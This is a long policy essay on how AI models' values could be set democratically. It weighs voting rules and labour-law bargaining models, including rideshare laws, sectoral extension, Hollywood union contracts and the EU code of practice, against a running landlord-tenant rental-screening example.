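One way to stop a split from changing the order is to rank rules by their agreement in the least favourable group, which gives B 70% and A 40% before and after the split. But a tiny group could then block almost anything. Another way is to raise each group's agreement rate to the power of its share of the population before multiplying. B then leads by 0.70 to 0.67, however many equal pieces the larger group is split into. Small groups lose most of their protection, though. A group of ten people out of 1,000 with only 5% agreement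 would lower a rule's score by just 3%.

### Giving each group its share

Multi-winner voting, which elects several winners at once, such as the members of a committee, takes a different approach to minorities. Bachmann and colleagues include it among the tools for giving the public control over the development of AI. Theorists have worked out guarantees for elections in which each voter can approve any number of candidates. One of these, "justified representation", applies when n people elect k winners. In any group of at least n/k people who all approve some candidate in common, at least one person must approve a winner.

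A stronger version guarantees larger groups more representation. If a group is ℓ times that size and its members all approve the same ℓ candidates, at least one member must approve ℓ or more of the winners. Proportional approval voting satisfies both versions. It chooses the set of winners that maximizes voters' total satisfaction, counting 1 point for a voter's first approved winner, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on.

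Suppose 600 people approve one list of ten rules, the other 400 approve a completely different list of ten, and the developer has room for only ten. Taking the rules with the most approvals would give the larger group all ten. Group-aware consensus would score every rule zero, because each has no support in one of the groups. Proportional approval voting would choose six rules from the larger group's list and four from the smaller's. It would give the same result if software divided the 600 into two groups, because it counts ballots without using group membership.

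This is useful where the rules can exist side by side. If there were enough of them, blind users could win a rule on how the model describes images without persuading a majority to care about it. With 1,000 voters and ten places, a group needs 100 people for the guarantee, so ten blind users would have to find 90 allies or ask for a document with 100 places.

The guarantee helps less with a single default, because only one option can win. Landlords and tenants could still use the method to elect a panel of ten to negotiate the default. The 250 people in the rental example who prefer the fuller help would be sure of two seats if they agreed on two candidates. Their two delegates could argue for letting landlords see a ranking after reading the forms themselves, or for another compromise that a yes/no ballot would not have included. If the other eight delegates refused, the proposal would lose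 eight to two.

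## One developer or the whole industry

Even if landlords and tenants agreed on a compromise, it would bind only the developer that accepted it. A landlord who disliked the new default could paste the same dozen forms into another company's assistant. Unions face a similar problem when one employer agrees to higher pay and its competitors don't. Some countries address this by extending an agreement to a whole industry, and a few American states have recently begun to do so for app-based drivers.

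### Whom each kind of agreement binds

In enterprise bargaining, a union negotiates with one employer, and the agreement binds that employer and the employees in the bargaining unit. Most private-sector bargaining in the United States works this way. Similarly, Anthropic's and OpenAI's public-input exercises could each change only one company's models.

In multi-employer bargaining, several employers negotiate together, usually through an association. The agreement binds the employers that authorised the association to act for them, and any that sign later. Hollywood studios bargain with screenwriters this way. After a five-month strike in 2023, the writers won a contract that lets them decide whether and how to use AI in their work and forbids studios from crediting AI as a writer, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance* (2026). A production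 company that never signed the contract doesn't have to follow it.

American law makes group bargaining voluntary for both sides, and either may withdraw under certain conditions. Law360's *High Court Turns Away Builder's 6th Circ. NLRB Challenge* reports that the Supreme Court let stand a ruling that allowed a union to withdraw from group negotiations.

Sectoral bargaining sets terms for a whole industry in a region or country. Unless a law extends the agreement, it binds only the companies in the employers' association. Legislators have found several ways to extend agreements to other companies.

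### Extending an agreement to companies that did not sign

In Germany, the labour ministry can apply an industry agreement to every employer in the industry if the union and the employers' association both ask. A committee with three members from each side must also approve this, so the employers' members can block it with a tied vote.

Until 2014, an agreement could be extended to the whole industry only if the employers already bound by it also employed at least half the industry's workers. This stopped a minority of firms from imposing their terms on the rest. But as firms left their associations, agreements covered fewer people, which made them harder to extend. Parliament replaced the rule with a looser test of public interest, but extensions are still rare. An agreement normally passes the new test if it has become predominant in its industry.

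France routinely extends agreements, but first checks how much support the negotiators have. To bargain for an industry, a union must meet several conditions, including winning at least 8% of the votes in that industry's workplace elections over a four-year cycle. To bargain at a single company, it needs 10%. An industry agreement must be signed by unions that together won at least 30% of the votes cast for qualifying unions, and it fails if unions with a majority of those votes object.

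Suppose four qualifying unions have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the votes. The union with 30% can sign alone. The union with 40% cannot stop it from signing without help, but can if the union with 20% also objects.

Employers' associations also have to meet an 8% threshold, measured by how many companies belong to them or how many people those companies employ. The labour minister can then extend the agreement to the whole industry. Associations can block the extension by objecting if their members together employ more than half the workers at all companies that belong to an association.

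A government could extend an agreement on model behaviour in much the same way, from the members of a developers' association to every developer in the market. But it would have trouble copying the French thresholds, which rely on regular workplace elections to measure each union's support. Tenants and AI users hold no such elections, so an official could not tell whether a tenants' union had the support of 8% of tenants or 0.8%.

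### New Zealand's statutory trigger

Extension starts with an agreement that some employers have accepted, but New Zealand's Fair Pay Agreements Act 2022 let a union start industry-wide talks without any employer's consent. The union needed the support of either 1,000 employees or 10% of those the agreement would cover. Alternatively, it could argue that the talks were in the public interest, for example because the work was badly paid.

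Employees and employers would each vote on the proposed agreement. If it failed its vote twice, a public body, the Employment Relations Authority, could set the terms. The agreement would then bind every employer in the industry or occupation it covered.

Officials allowed several sets of talks to begin, including for bus drivers and hospitality workers. A new government repealed the Act in December 2023, about a year after it took effect. No one had concluded an agreement by then, so there is no evidence of how such agreements would have affected pay or jobs.

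The trigger of 1,000 signatures was deliberately low. That is 2% of an industry of 50,000 people, but it would be 0.001% of the users of an assistant with 100 million. That might be enough to make developers answer a proposal, but such a small group should not be able to decide for everyone else. New Zealand dealt with this problem by holding a separate vote at the end.

### Ride-hailing drivers in Massachusetts and California

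Uber and Lyft treat their American drivers as independent contractors. Federal bargaining law does not cover contractors, so states can write their own rules for them. Massachusetts voters approved a bargaining law in November 2024, and California passed one in October 2025. *Two Paths for Rideshare Organizing* (Fong, 2026) reports that Illinois followed in August 2026. Campaigners count about 70,000 drivers in Massachusetts and 800,000 in California.

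The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act Giving Transportation Network Drivers the Option to Form a Union* and the California Legislature's *AB-1340 Transportation network company drivers* (2025) each put all the drivers into one bargaining unit, whichever app they use. The table sets out the main rules in both laws.

| Rule | Massachusetts | California |
|---|---|---|
| Rides in six months needed to enter the count | 5 | 20 |
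| "Active driver" | More rides than the median driver in the count | At least as many as the median |
| Support needed to get drivers' contact details or ask for an election | 5% of active drivers | 10% |
| Support needed to represent everyone without an election | 25%, if nobody mounts a challenge within 7 days | 30%, if nobody mounts a challenge within 30 days |
| Companies bound | All qualifying companies | The largest companies, down to the one that brings the total to 95% of rides |
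| Companies that must approve an agreement | At least two, with 80% of rides | The two largest, and enough others to reach 80% of rides |
| Final approval | The state's Secretary of Labor | The state's labour board |

A union in California doesn't have to wait if it has a majority. In Massachusetts, the approval rule for companies applies only if they haven't formed an association to negotiate for them.

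When the cutoff is a median, a driver's vote depends on how much other people drive. Suppose five drivers completed 6, 10, 15, 200 and 700 rides. Massachusetts counts all five, so the median is 15, and the drivers with 200 and 700 rides are active. California leaves out the three who drove least. The median of the remaining two is 450, so only the driver with 700 rides is active. Because California excludes more of the drivers with few rides, the remaining drivers need more rides to count as active.

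About half of the drivers counted are active, so a union can come to represent all drivers with the support of about one in eight of those counted in Massachusetts and about 15% in California. California's legislators reasoned that people with "more than a casual or short-term relationship" with the industry have a greater interest in the choice.

Rideshare Drivers United, a rival drivers' group in California, wants a free vote and a transparent threshold for taking part in it. It is right about transparency, because the median changes every quarter and drivers cannot know beforehand how many rides they will need. The California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *Transportation network company drivers* (2025) records that a coalition of business and community groups also objected that 30% could choose for 100% without a vote. An election can be held only if another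 organisation or enough drivers ask for one in time.

The events of 2026 show how much depends on which organisations may seek to represent drivers. Under California's law, a drivers' organisation must have campaigned for drivers for at least five years and have experience of collective bargaining, or belong to a larger organisation that does. KQED reported that in August, during the California Gig Workers Union's 30-day wait, the labour board considered no other organisation eligible to submit evidence of support. *California Rideshare Union Recognized* (Song, 2026) and *California's Lyft and Uber drivers union is official* (Leathley, 2026) report that the board recognised the union in September. Only unions without a majority have to wait, so this one probably had the support of between 30% and 50% of active drivers.

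Massachusetts is further along. The state Department of Labor Relations' *Certification of Exclusive Bargaining Representative* (2026) made the App Drivers Union the drivers' representative on 22 May. It covers Uber, Lyft, three smaller companies and any qualifying company that later operates in the state, so a qualifying newcomer will have to deal with the union from its first day.

Solis (2026) reports in *Rideshare drivers plan rally amid Uber, Lyft contract talks* that by November the union and the companies disagreed about how the companies cut drivers off from their apps. Thousands of drivers rallied while the talks continued (CBS News' *Massachusetts Uber and Lyft drivers demand better pay, protections*). The law's 180 days for reaching an agreement ran out on 18 November, so the union can now ask for a mediator and, if mediation fails, an arbitrator. Before an arbitrator takes over,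 drivers with at least 100 trips in the previous quarter vote on whether to go ahead or drop the union. Neither state had a known contract in early December.

In Massachusetts, an arbitrator can set pay for the whole industry, subject to the Secretary's approval. In California, an arbitrator's decisions are binding on certain subjects, such as appeals by drivers who have lost access to the app, but not on pay above the legal minimum.

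California's law also leaves each company in "exclusive control" of its software, prices and algorithm. Drivers can bargain over appeals against the algorithm's decisions, but they cannot make the company change the algorithm. A similar clause in a law on AI models would leave landlords and tenants with little to negotiate, because the screening default is part of the product. They might win applicants the right to appeal a ranking, but the developer alone would decide whether its assistant ranked people at all. The Massachusetts law has no such clause and requires companies to bargain over the criteria for removing drivers.

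Fong raises a broader concern that these laws may make the companies' business model look more acceptable, because they give drivers a union but leave them as contractors, without the minimum wage and other protections employees have. British Columbia instead reclassified app workers as employees. About 1,000 Uber drivers in its capital, Victoria, won a contract in April 2026, which Fong describes as the first of its kind in North America. That contract is already in place, though it covers far fewer people than the American laws might.

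### Wider coverage and its costs

Sectoral agreements can cover many people who never joined a union. In France, collective agreements cover nearly all employees, although about one in ten belongs to a union. In Germany, where extensions are rare, they cover about half. In the American private sector, where bargaining is mostly with single employers, they cover slightly more than the 6% who are union members. Extension clearly accounts for some of this gap, because it reaches people whose employers would never have negotiated, but the level of bargaining doesn't explain all of it, since these countries differ in many other ways.

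A law that covers a whole industry can also have little effect. In *Empowering American Workers in the Age of AI*, Ramamurti suggests that workers across an industry could negotiate with employers over the use of AI, and cites California's Fast Food Council as a precedent. The council includes representatives of workers and employers and can set binding standards. But Fong reports that by September 2026 it had not met for over a year because the governor had not appointed a chair. The fast-food chains had accepted the council and a $20 hourly minimum wage after legislators dropped a rule that would have made the chains jointly liable for what their franchisees did.

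Critics object that uniform terms ignore differences between companies and can keep small firms out of a market. Large companies may even welcome expensive rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. In a 2012 study of South Africa, where the government extends many agreements, the economist Jeremy Magruder estimated that these agreements reduced employment in an industry by 8–13%, with the losses concentrated in small firms. Those agreements set wages, so the figures are a poor guide to the cost of rules about how a model behaves.

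Writing a new rule for an assistant may cost very little, but testing whether the assistant follows it, and retraining it when it doesn't, costs more. That expense would be harder for a company with ten employees to bear than for Google. An industry body could reduce it by sharing test questions and training examples.

Legislators have tried several ways to protect small firms. France can extend an agreement only if the agreement includes terms for companies with fewer than 50 employees or justifies leaving them out. In Massachusetts, a company with fewer than 50 drivers may send an arbitrator written arguments but has no right to present its case in person. California exempts the smallest companies but lets them join an agreement for the rest of its term. A company that has not joined may not advertise that the agreement binds it.

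These exemptions can help a small company gain customers by letting it avoid rules its rivals must follow. California limits this advantage, because the agreement binds a company as soon as it grows enough to pass the 95% test.

### Six differences for model values

The table compares a per-developer arrangement, which covers one company's models, with a sectoral arrangement, which covers the whole industry.

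| | Per-developer | Sectoral |
|---|---|---|
| Constituency | People who use or are affected by one company's models | People who use or are affected by any company's models |
| People who use several models | A say in each company's process | One say in a joint process |
| Competition | Users can leave for a less strict rival | Rivals follow the same rule |
| Variety | Companies can try different rules | Less variety, so a mistake spreads further |
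| Open-weight and foreign developers | Only those that agree | Potentially all that supply the market |
| Enforcement | Relies on one company's promise or contract | Can use common tests and a public agency |

An industry-wide constituency helps people who are affected by models without using them. A tenant who applies for ten flats may have her applications handled by several companies' assistants without learning which companies. If each developer ran its own process, she would have to identify those companies and take part in each process, whereas an industry-wide process would require her to show only that she rents or is looking for a home.

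To count people who use several models only once, the organisers of an industry-wide vote would have to combine the companies' lists. California's labour board does this for drivers, listing each person once with all the companies they have driven for. The board can easily recognise the same person on two lists because the companies report every driver's licence number. AI accounts have no such number. If 80 landlords use three assistants between them, with 15 using two and the rest using one, the companies' lists will show 95 names or email addresses, and somebody will have to work out which belong to the same people. If each developer held its own vote, those 15 could vote twice, since each vote would decide a different company's default.

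An industry should be more cautious about agreeing on how models should judge people than about agreeing on when they shouldn't. Suppose three assistants rank applicants by different criteria, and each wrongly puts one applicant in five at the bottom. If their mistakes were independent, only one applicant in 125 would be wrongly put at the bottom by all three. If a sectoral agreement gave them identical criteria, it could be one in five. In practice, the three would probably share some mistakes even without an agreement, because developers train their models on similar material. A sectoral rule against ranking applicants doesn't carry this risk because it gives the assistants no shared criteria.

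Sectoral arrangements reach foreign developers only if a law gives somebody power over those developers. Massachusetts can bind a foreign ride-hailing company because the company needs the state's permission to carry passengers there. A developer abroad that publishes its model's weights needs no such permission, and may not know where people use the model. A law could instead bind the rental websites that build the model into their services, wherever its developer is, but that law would not cover a landlord who runs his own copy.

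Enforcement would need statistics, because a model may follow a rule only most of the time. An agency could send the same 500 invented rental requests to every assistant and count how often each follows the agreed default. If an assistant's true rate is 90%, the test will usually give a figure between about 87% and 93%. If the agreement required 90% on the test, such an assistant would fail about half the time by chance, so the agreement would need to allow a margin or require a second test. A tenants' union could run this test on one company's assistant, but testing every assistant would also show which companies' assistants follow the default least often.

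An agency needs legal powers too. California's agency can seek penalties of up to $10,000 a day from companies that fail to report their rides. But legislators forgot to say how anyone could appeal its decisions on unfair practices or have a court enforce them, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Transportation network company drivers* (2026). The state Assembly had passed a bill to correct this, by 69 votes to 7, when the committee considered it in June.

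### Three developers, one of which refuses

Suppose three developers, Ash, Birch and Cedar, make AI assistants that together receive all 1,000 requests landlords send each month for help with applicants. All three assistants rank applicants by default. Tenants then persuade Ash and Birch to change this default, but Cedar refuses.

How much this matters depends on what Ash and Birch have agreed. If they adopt the narrower default, landlords who want a ranking can still get one by asking, so few landlords have a reason to leave. If they ban rankings altogether, many more will leave. The table assumes 4% of their requests move to Cedar in the first case and 40% in the second.

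| Requests per month | Ash | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agreement | 500 | 350 | 150 |
| Ash and Birch adopt the narrower default | 480 | 336 | 184 |
| Ash and Birch ban rankings | 300 | 210 | 490 |

Competition is therefore a weak objection to a stricter default in one company's model, but a strong objection to a rule that users can't override. Even the ban would help tenants to some extent, because about half of all requests would no longer produce a ranking. But Ash and Birch would each lose two-fifths of this business and might not renew the agreement.

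Under California's rules, Cedar could not have stayed out. Ash and Birch are the two largest companies and together have 85% of requests, so they could approve an agreement. It would also bind Cedar, because Ash and Birch fall short of 95% without Cedar. If Cedar had only 4% of requests, it would be exempt until it grew.

If Birch refused, there would be no agreement unless an arbitrator could impose one, because Ash and Cedar together have only 65% of requests. California's rule gives a veto to each of the two largest companies but not to the third. Cedar would gain a veto if Ash and Birch banned rankings voluntarily before the law took effect, because Cedar would by then be the largest company.

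Cedar might also persuade a court that the ban was unlawful as applied to it. The California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement explains that the bill that became California's law had a procedure for this. The labour board would call emergency talks on the disputed term. If the talks produced no agreement within 30 days, the union or any of the other companies could cancel the whole agreement. A similar procedure for tenants would make Ash and Birch more willing to sign, since they would not be bound by a rule that no longer applied to Cedar, but Cedar's lawsuit could also lead to the loss of everything else the tenants had won.

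All this assumes that somebody can measure each company's market share. Requests are harder to count than rides, because one landlord might paste in a dozen forms at once and another might paste them in one at a time. If the law counted requests, a company could change its share by redesigning its product.

### The European Union's code of practice

The European Union already has an industry-wide code for developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and include the models behind most AI assistants. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes ways for these developers to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act.

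Independent experts chosen by the EU's AI Office wrote the code, with comments from nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, companies that build on their models, civil society groups, copyright holders and academics. Nobody elected the participants. They took part as experts or for organisations, so someone with no special knowledge and no organisation behind them had little chance of a place. Developers also had separate workshops with the experts drafting the code, which some campaigners criticised as privileged access.

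Signing the code is voluntary. By August 2025, more than two dozen companies had signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Unlike Cedar, which faces only a voluntary agreement, Meta is bound by the Act whether or not it signs the code. A developer that refuses to sign must show in some other way that it meets its duties. The Act also covers companies outside Europe that supply models there, and allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It exempts some open-weight models from part of the paperwork, but not those it classes as posing a systemic risk. Because the underlying duties are compulsory, refusing to sign is less attractive in the EU than it would be under a purely voluntary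 agreement.

Very little of the code concerns a model's values. Its three chapters cover documentation, copyright and severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The safety chapter calls for developers of the most capable models to tell the AI Office which principles they intend a model to follow, how it should rank them and which subjects it should refuse. This information amounts to a values document, but the code doesn't specify which values it should contain or whom developers should consult about it.

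The code therefore shows that competing developers, including foreign ones, can accept common rules backed by a regulator. It is weaker evidence that they would accept common values. Companies and governments broadly agree that a model shouldn't help anyone build a biological weapon, but an industry-wide process would also have to decide between landlords and tenants, who disagree about tenant screening.

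### A common floor with room for additions

Some decisions can be made for a whole industry and others in each workplace. The Center for Labor and Just Economy's *Worker Power and Voice in the AI Response* (2024) proposes this for employers' use of AI. Commissions of worker and employer representatives would negotiate minimum standards for each industry. In each workplace that used AI to watch or judge workers, the workers would also elect a monitor to help them with complaints and report companies that broke the standards.

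A similar design for model values would set a sectoral floor that every developer had to respect and could add to after consulting its own constituency. For rental screening, the floor might require assistants to give a reason for any low ranking and to ignore an applicant's health. Ash might then agree with tenants not to rank applicants by default, while Birch might keep the fuller default after consulting landlords. Both would respect the floor, and tenants could compare the results before the next round of talks.

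Such an arrangement needs a rule for conflicts between the levels. Under German law, an individual contract may depart from the collective agreement if the agreement allows it or if the change favours the employee. Similarly, under California's bill, the sectoral agreement sets minimum standards and prevails over a driver's contract with a company, but it cannot take away rights the driver already has.

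These rules work because everyone knows which changes favour a worker, such as higher pay. Changes to a model's default have no such clear direction, since narrower help favours tenants and fuller help favours landlords. The floor can't just require developers to be "at least as cautious" either, because an assistant that refuses to discuss rental applications at all would also fail the tenant who wants help with hers. The floor would have to specify whom it protects. If it protected applicants, a developer could add safeguards for them but could not remove any to please landlords.

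Even then, two safeguards for the same person can conflict. Suppose Ash promised to send both the applicant and the landlord a full explanation of anything the assistant told the landlord about her. If she had mentioned an illness on her form, the explanation might reveal it to a landlord who had overlooked it. The promise and the floor's rule on health both protect applicants, so asking which one favours her does not resolve the conflict. Letting her choose between them would resolve it, as long as the landlord could not see that she had made a choice.

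France instead divides subjects between company and industry agreements. Since 2017, a company's own agreement has prevailed over the industry's on most subjects. On 13 listed subjects, including minimum pay, the industry's agreement prevails unless the company's offers at least equivalent guarantees. For AI models, the industry's list might include rules that protect people outside the conversation, such as applicants, and rules that would drive users to a rival if only one developer adopted them. Developers could settle tone, humour and the length of answers with their own users.

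Some subjects would be hard to classify as either style or screening. The length of an answer could affect screening even though it seems harmless, because an assistant that summarises each applicant in one line will leave out the explanation for a gap in employment. If each developer classified subjects for itself, Birch could call almost anything style, so a body that neither Birch nor its rivals control should decide.

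## How far people affected by AI resemble employees

Labour law's methods serve employees, so anyone who wants to apply them to a model's values has to explain why they fit. The case for borrowing them has four steps:

1. Many people depend on terms that one decision-maker sets.
2. None of them can negotiate those terms alone.
3. Labour law has methods for defining and representing groups of people in that position.
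4. Those methods therefore suit decisions about a model's values.

Employees fit this description well. When Congress passed the *National Labor Relations Act*, one of its stated reasons was that employees and employers had unequal bargaining power. Some people affected by AI models fit the description better than others. The argument also leaves out that bargaining works for employees partly because they can stop work together and the law protects them when they do.

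### Dependence on a developer's terms

An employee usually gets most of her income from one employer and can take months to change jobs, whereas a landlord who dislikes one assistant's default can open another company's assistant in minutes. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Kevin Baum (2025) discuss an assistant that refuses to buy meat. They think its owner is as free as a customer at a vegan supermarket, as long as he can easily buy meat some other way. He would be less free if everyone had to shop through the same assistant.

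According to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026), dependence on a technology company threatens people's rights most when four conditions coincide. People need the service to take part in economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can effectively review them. A landlord who uses an AI assistant to rank rental applicants may not know how it works, but he can replace it. An applicant comes close to meeting all four conditions. She needs a home, can't replace the assistant the landlord chose, and can't see how it ranked her, and nobody has to hear her appeal.

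The first step of the argument is therefore more convincing for people who never use the model than for its customers. But the applicant depends more directly on the landlord than on the developer. If the assistant refused to rank anyone, the landlord could still turn her down for a bad reason. An employer sets wages directly, whereas a developer only influences the landlord's decision.

The second step also fits applicants better. A single applicant can't get a large company to rewrite a default, but a landlord can override it without negotiating, and a letting website that spends enough on the model may be able to negotiate its own terms.

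### Two proposals for organised bargaining

The political scientist Henry Farrell thinks organised groups do more for democracy than consultation does. He made the case in *There's a model for democratizing AI* (2023), published in his newsletter Programmable Mutter just after the actors' union SAG-AFTRA reached a deal with the Hollywood studios. OpenAI had recently offered grants for democratic experiments. Farrell objected that the results would not bind the company, and that it would gladly let others answer its sample questions, such as when a model should criticise public figures, because none of them threatened its profits.

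Farrell draws on the political scientist Hahrie Han, who argues that people often have no clear preference about a policy because they can't tell how it would affect them. A union helps its members work out which interests they share, argues for those interests and explains the result to the members. Unlike a thousand people who fill in a survey separately, a union can also have what the economist J. K. Galbraith called countervailing power, which is the power to check an opponent who would otherwise dominate.

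Farrell wants people to decide democratically who gets what from new technology, as well as how a model depicts politicians. That is more than a values document covers. He also accepts that some groups will lose, since what is good for dockworkers may not be good for consumers. His example shows what an established union can win after months on strike, but it is less help to tenants who have no union and nothing to strike against.

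A second proposal concerns the information that developers use to build models. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) start from the fact that information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero. AI makes it easier to extract value from anything public. They expect journalists, researchers and artists to earn less from their work and produce less of it, while the gains go to the companies with the most capital.

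Vincent and colleagues propose that data producers pool their data and have a trusted organisation negotiate over its use. The negotiations would cover payment, reporting and limits on what companies may build with the data. They say consumers and local or religious communities could do this too, since these groups also generate data.

The limits on use come closest to a model's values. A housing forum, for example, could license its members' posts on condition that nobody used the resulting model to rank rental applicants. But only people with data to license would have a say in the decision. That would include a landlord with years of useful posts but leave out a tenant who had never posted.

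### What Hollywood's unions have won

The screenwriters' 2023 contract, which followed their strike, lets them decide whether to use AI and also restricts how companies use it. According to the Writers Guild of America's summary (WGA, 2023), AI can't write or rewrite scripts, and companies can't use its output to undermine a writer's credit. Writers must also be told if material the companies give them came from AI. The WGA reserved the right to argue that training AI on its members' work is unlawful or breaches the contract.

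The writers' new contract runs until May 2030. It keeps these protections and requires companies to notify the union if they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system (WGA, 2026). The union can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers. The union's summary does not include a right to veto the licence.

Actors approved their own four-year contract in June 2026, with 91.42% of votes in favour, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Summer 2026* (2026). Only about 19% of eligible members voted, as Dalton (2026), in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, reports, so about 17% of them actively approved it. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out its terms on AI. They include the following:

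- Producers say they do not intend to give a human role to a "synthetic", an AI-generated performer who isn't based on an identifiable person, unless it adds "significant additional value". They must notify the union and bargain first.
- If a producer breaks these commitments, the union can go to arbitration and may win more than a human actor would have earned.
- From July 2027, new productions need an actor's consent to dub a performance into another language with a digital replica of the actor.
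- During a strike, producers can't use a replica for work that needs the actor's consent and that the actor could refuse to do.

TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that the contract does not define "significant additional value". The union had been expected to ask producers to pay a human actor's wage into a fund whenever they used a synthetic performer. Studio sources called this unacceptable because such use was still hypothetical.

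According to SAG-AFTRA, a separate contract for commercials forbids training AI on performers' data without their consent. Marciniak describes agreements by the NewsGuild, a journalists' union, that protect its members' work and require human oversight of AI-assisted journalism. He also cites a Spanish law that makes delivery companies explain to workers' representatives the rules behind algorithms that affect working conditions.

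All these rules concern how employers use AI at work or what they do with workers' output, and none determines how a developer's model should behave for the public. A studio could keep every promise to its actors without changing how the model it uses ranks rental applicants. The unions could also decide more easily whose preferences to count, because they were negotiating mainly about their members' own jobs.

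### What people can withhold

The 2023 strikes hurt the studios because the studios needed writers and actors. The new rule on replicas suggests that actors worry about AI weakening future strikes. Rental applicants can't strike, because they do no work for the developer. They could refuse to apply to landlords who use its assistant, but when a dozen people want each flat, that would only improve the other applicants' chances.

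Tenants who use the assistant could cancel their subscriptions. In the rental example, 140 of the 300 regular users are tenants but not landlords. If all 140 left, the developer would lose 47% of its regular users in that population and would surely notice. If one in ten left, it would lose less than 5%. Each tenant who left would give up a tool that was useful for other things, while a narrower default would benefit tenants whether or not they had joined the boycott. The other 420 people who are only tenants use the assistant too little to qualify as regular users, or not at all, so they have little or nothing to cancel.

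Vincent and colleagues want people who produce information to stop developers from training on it without negotiating. This could work for a group with new information that developers can't get elsewhere, such as detailed health records. It would be weaker for the housing forum, because developers may already have copies of its old posts. A developer without a licence might also train its model on answers from the model of a competitor that had paid for a licence.

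Vincent and colleagues also call for better ways to measure how much particular data improves a model, so that data producers can tell whether an offer is fair. Most individuals' data would probably improve a model very little. Bargaining over data therefore gives power to people whose data is scarce, who may not be the people most affected by the model's behavior.

A legal duty to bargain would at least get tenants a meeting, but it would not require the developer to agree to anything. Tenants would need some substitute for a strike, perhaps binding arbitration like that available to some ride-hailing drivers.

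### Antitrust law outside employment

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from fixing prices or jointly refusing to deal with a customer. Congress made exceptions for unions, beginning with the Clayton Act of 1914, but these mainly protect employees. *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) concerned private lawyers in Washington, D.C., who represented poor defendants and stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court held that their boycott was illegal price-fixing, even though better pay might have helped their clients.

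Freelance writers who jointly refused to license their work to a developer until it paid more would risk the same result. Vincent and colleagues think these legal doubts may be the most basic obstacle to their plan. They ask competition authorities to publish "safe harbor" rules telling producers which joint ventures are lawful, and suggest that American states might be able to protect some arrangements themselves. They also concede that workers acting together could form a cartel that harms the market.

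Tenants who only wanted a narrower default would face less legal risk because they have nothing to sell to the developer. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected a nonviolent boycott of white merchants in Mississippi by Black residents demanding equal treatment. A tenants' boycott over fair screening would be closer to that boycott than to a campaign for higher fees.

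The developers might face more antitrust risk than the tenants. If Ash and Birch both promised to stop ranking applicants, they would be competitors agreeing to withdraw something their customers want. Employers who bargain together with a union have some protection from antitrust law, but a tenants' association is not a labour union. An industry-wide agreement would probably need a statute permitting it.

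### Elected governments as representatives

If a statute is necessary anyway, legislators could decide the matter themselves. *Against “Democratizing AI”* (Himmelreich, 2022) opposes calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. Himmelreich argues that broad participation meets no real demand for legitimacy, overlaps with existing governance, and uses so many resources that it leads to injustice. He also thinks it creates moral blind spots and is the wrong response to the injustices its supporters want to correct. He would rather improve the democratic quality of the administrative and executive side of government.

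The objection about resources is serious for tenants. A landlords' association can pay someone to attend every meeting, while a tenant with two jobs can't spend four weekends on an assembly. A union partly solves this by sending one person on behalf of hundreds, though somebody still has to pay that person.

The claim that participation duplicates government is less convincing, because it would also count against unions. Employees already elect the legislators who set minimum wages and safety standards, and they are still allowed to bargain for more. A statute can't cover every shift pattern or every default in a values document.

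But a tenants' agreement would go further than most employment contracts, since it would govern applicants who had never joined the group. *Power to the People? (2022)* accepts that participation can improve AI systems but argues that exercises run by private actors cannot substitute for democratic politics. Elected legislators have a better claim to make general rules about housing. In the rental example, they have not chosen between the two defaults. If they later banned AI ranking of applicants, the developer would have to comply regardless of what landlords and tenants had agreed.

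Vincent and colleagues doubt that governments will fill such gaps, because AI companies have political influence, regulators are slow, and rules are hard to coordinate across borders. This is a good reason not to wait for legislation, although a tenants' union might be even weaker against the same companies. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) defend participation more directly. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, they describe eight common sceptical arguments as "traps" that look plausible but rest on misconceptions. The two sides may be closer than their titles suggest, since Himmelreich says the main question is how, rather than whether, to democratise AI.

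### Whether experts should choose instead

A developer could also leave the choice to specialists in ethics and housing. Steingrüber and Baum call this an epistocratic approach, meaning rule by those who know most, and compare it with letting the affected people decide. They consider two kinds of reason for favoring the affected people. One is that they would choose better, and the other is that imposing values on them would be wrong even if experts chose well.

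People may choose better than experts because they know their own interests, and experts have biases that could disadvantage groups unlike themselves. Steingrüber and Baum reply that voters sometimes seem to choose against their own interests, and that defenders of democracy have to show their methods would be less biased than the experts'.

Another reason comes from Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose each voter independently has a 55% chance of picking the right one of two options. A majority of 101 such voters is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 is right more than 99.9% of the time. If each voter has only a 45% chance, the larger group is almost certain to be wrong. A majority of nine experts who are each right 70% of the time is right in about 90% of cases, more often than the 101 voters with a 55% chance each.

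The theorem also assumes that one option is correct. Steingrüber and Baum point out that this is hard to reconcile with a common argument for democracy, that nobody can be sure whether moral questions have correct answers. The assumption also fits the screening default badly because landlords and tenants are mostly voting for what they want. A tenant majority would show that tenants outnumber landlords, not that the narrower default is right.

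The case against imposing values depends on the claim that doing so is coercive. Steingrüber and Baum think its supporters must show four things: that a model's rules can coerce its users, that this would be unjustified, that a democratic process could justify it, and that experts could not prevent it. They find difficulties with all four. A user who can easily switch to another model isn't coerced, so experts could avoid the problem by making sure models with different values are available. The rules of a democratic process also need justifying, as does the choice of who votes. If people agree only on very general principles, someone will have to decide the details.

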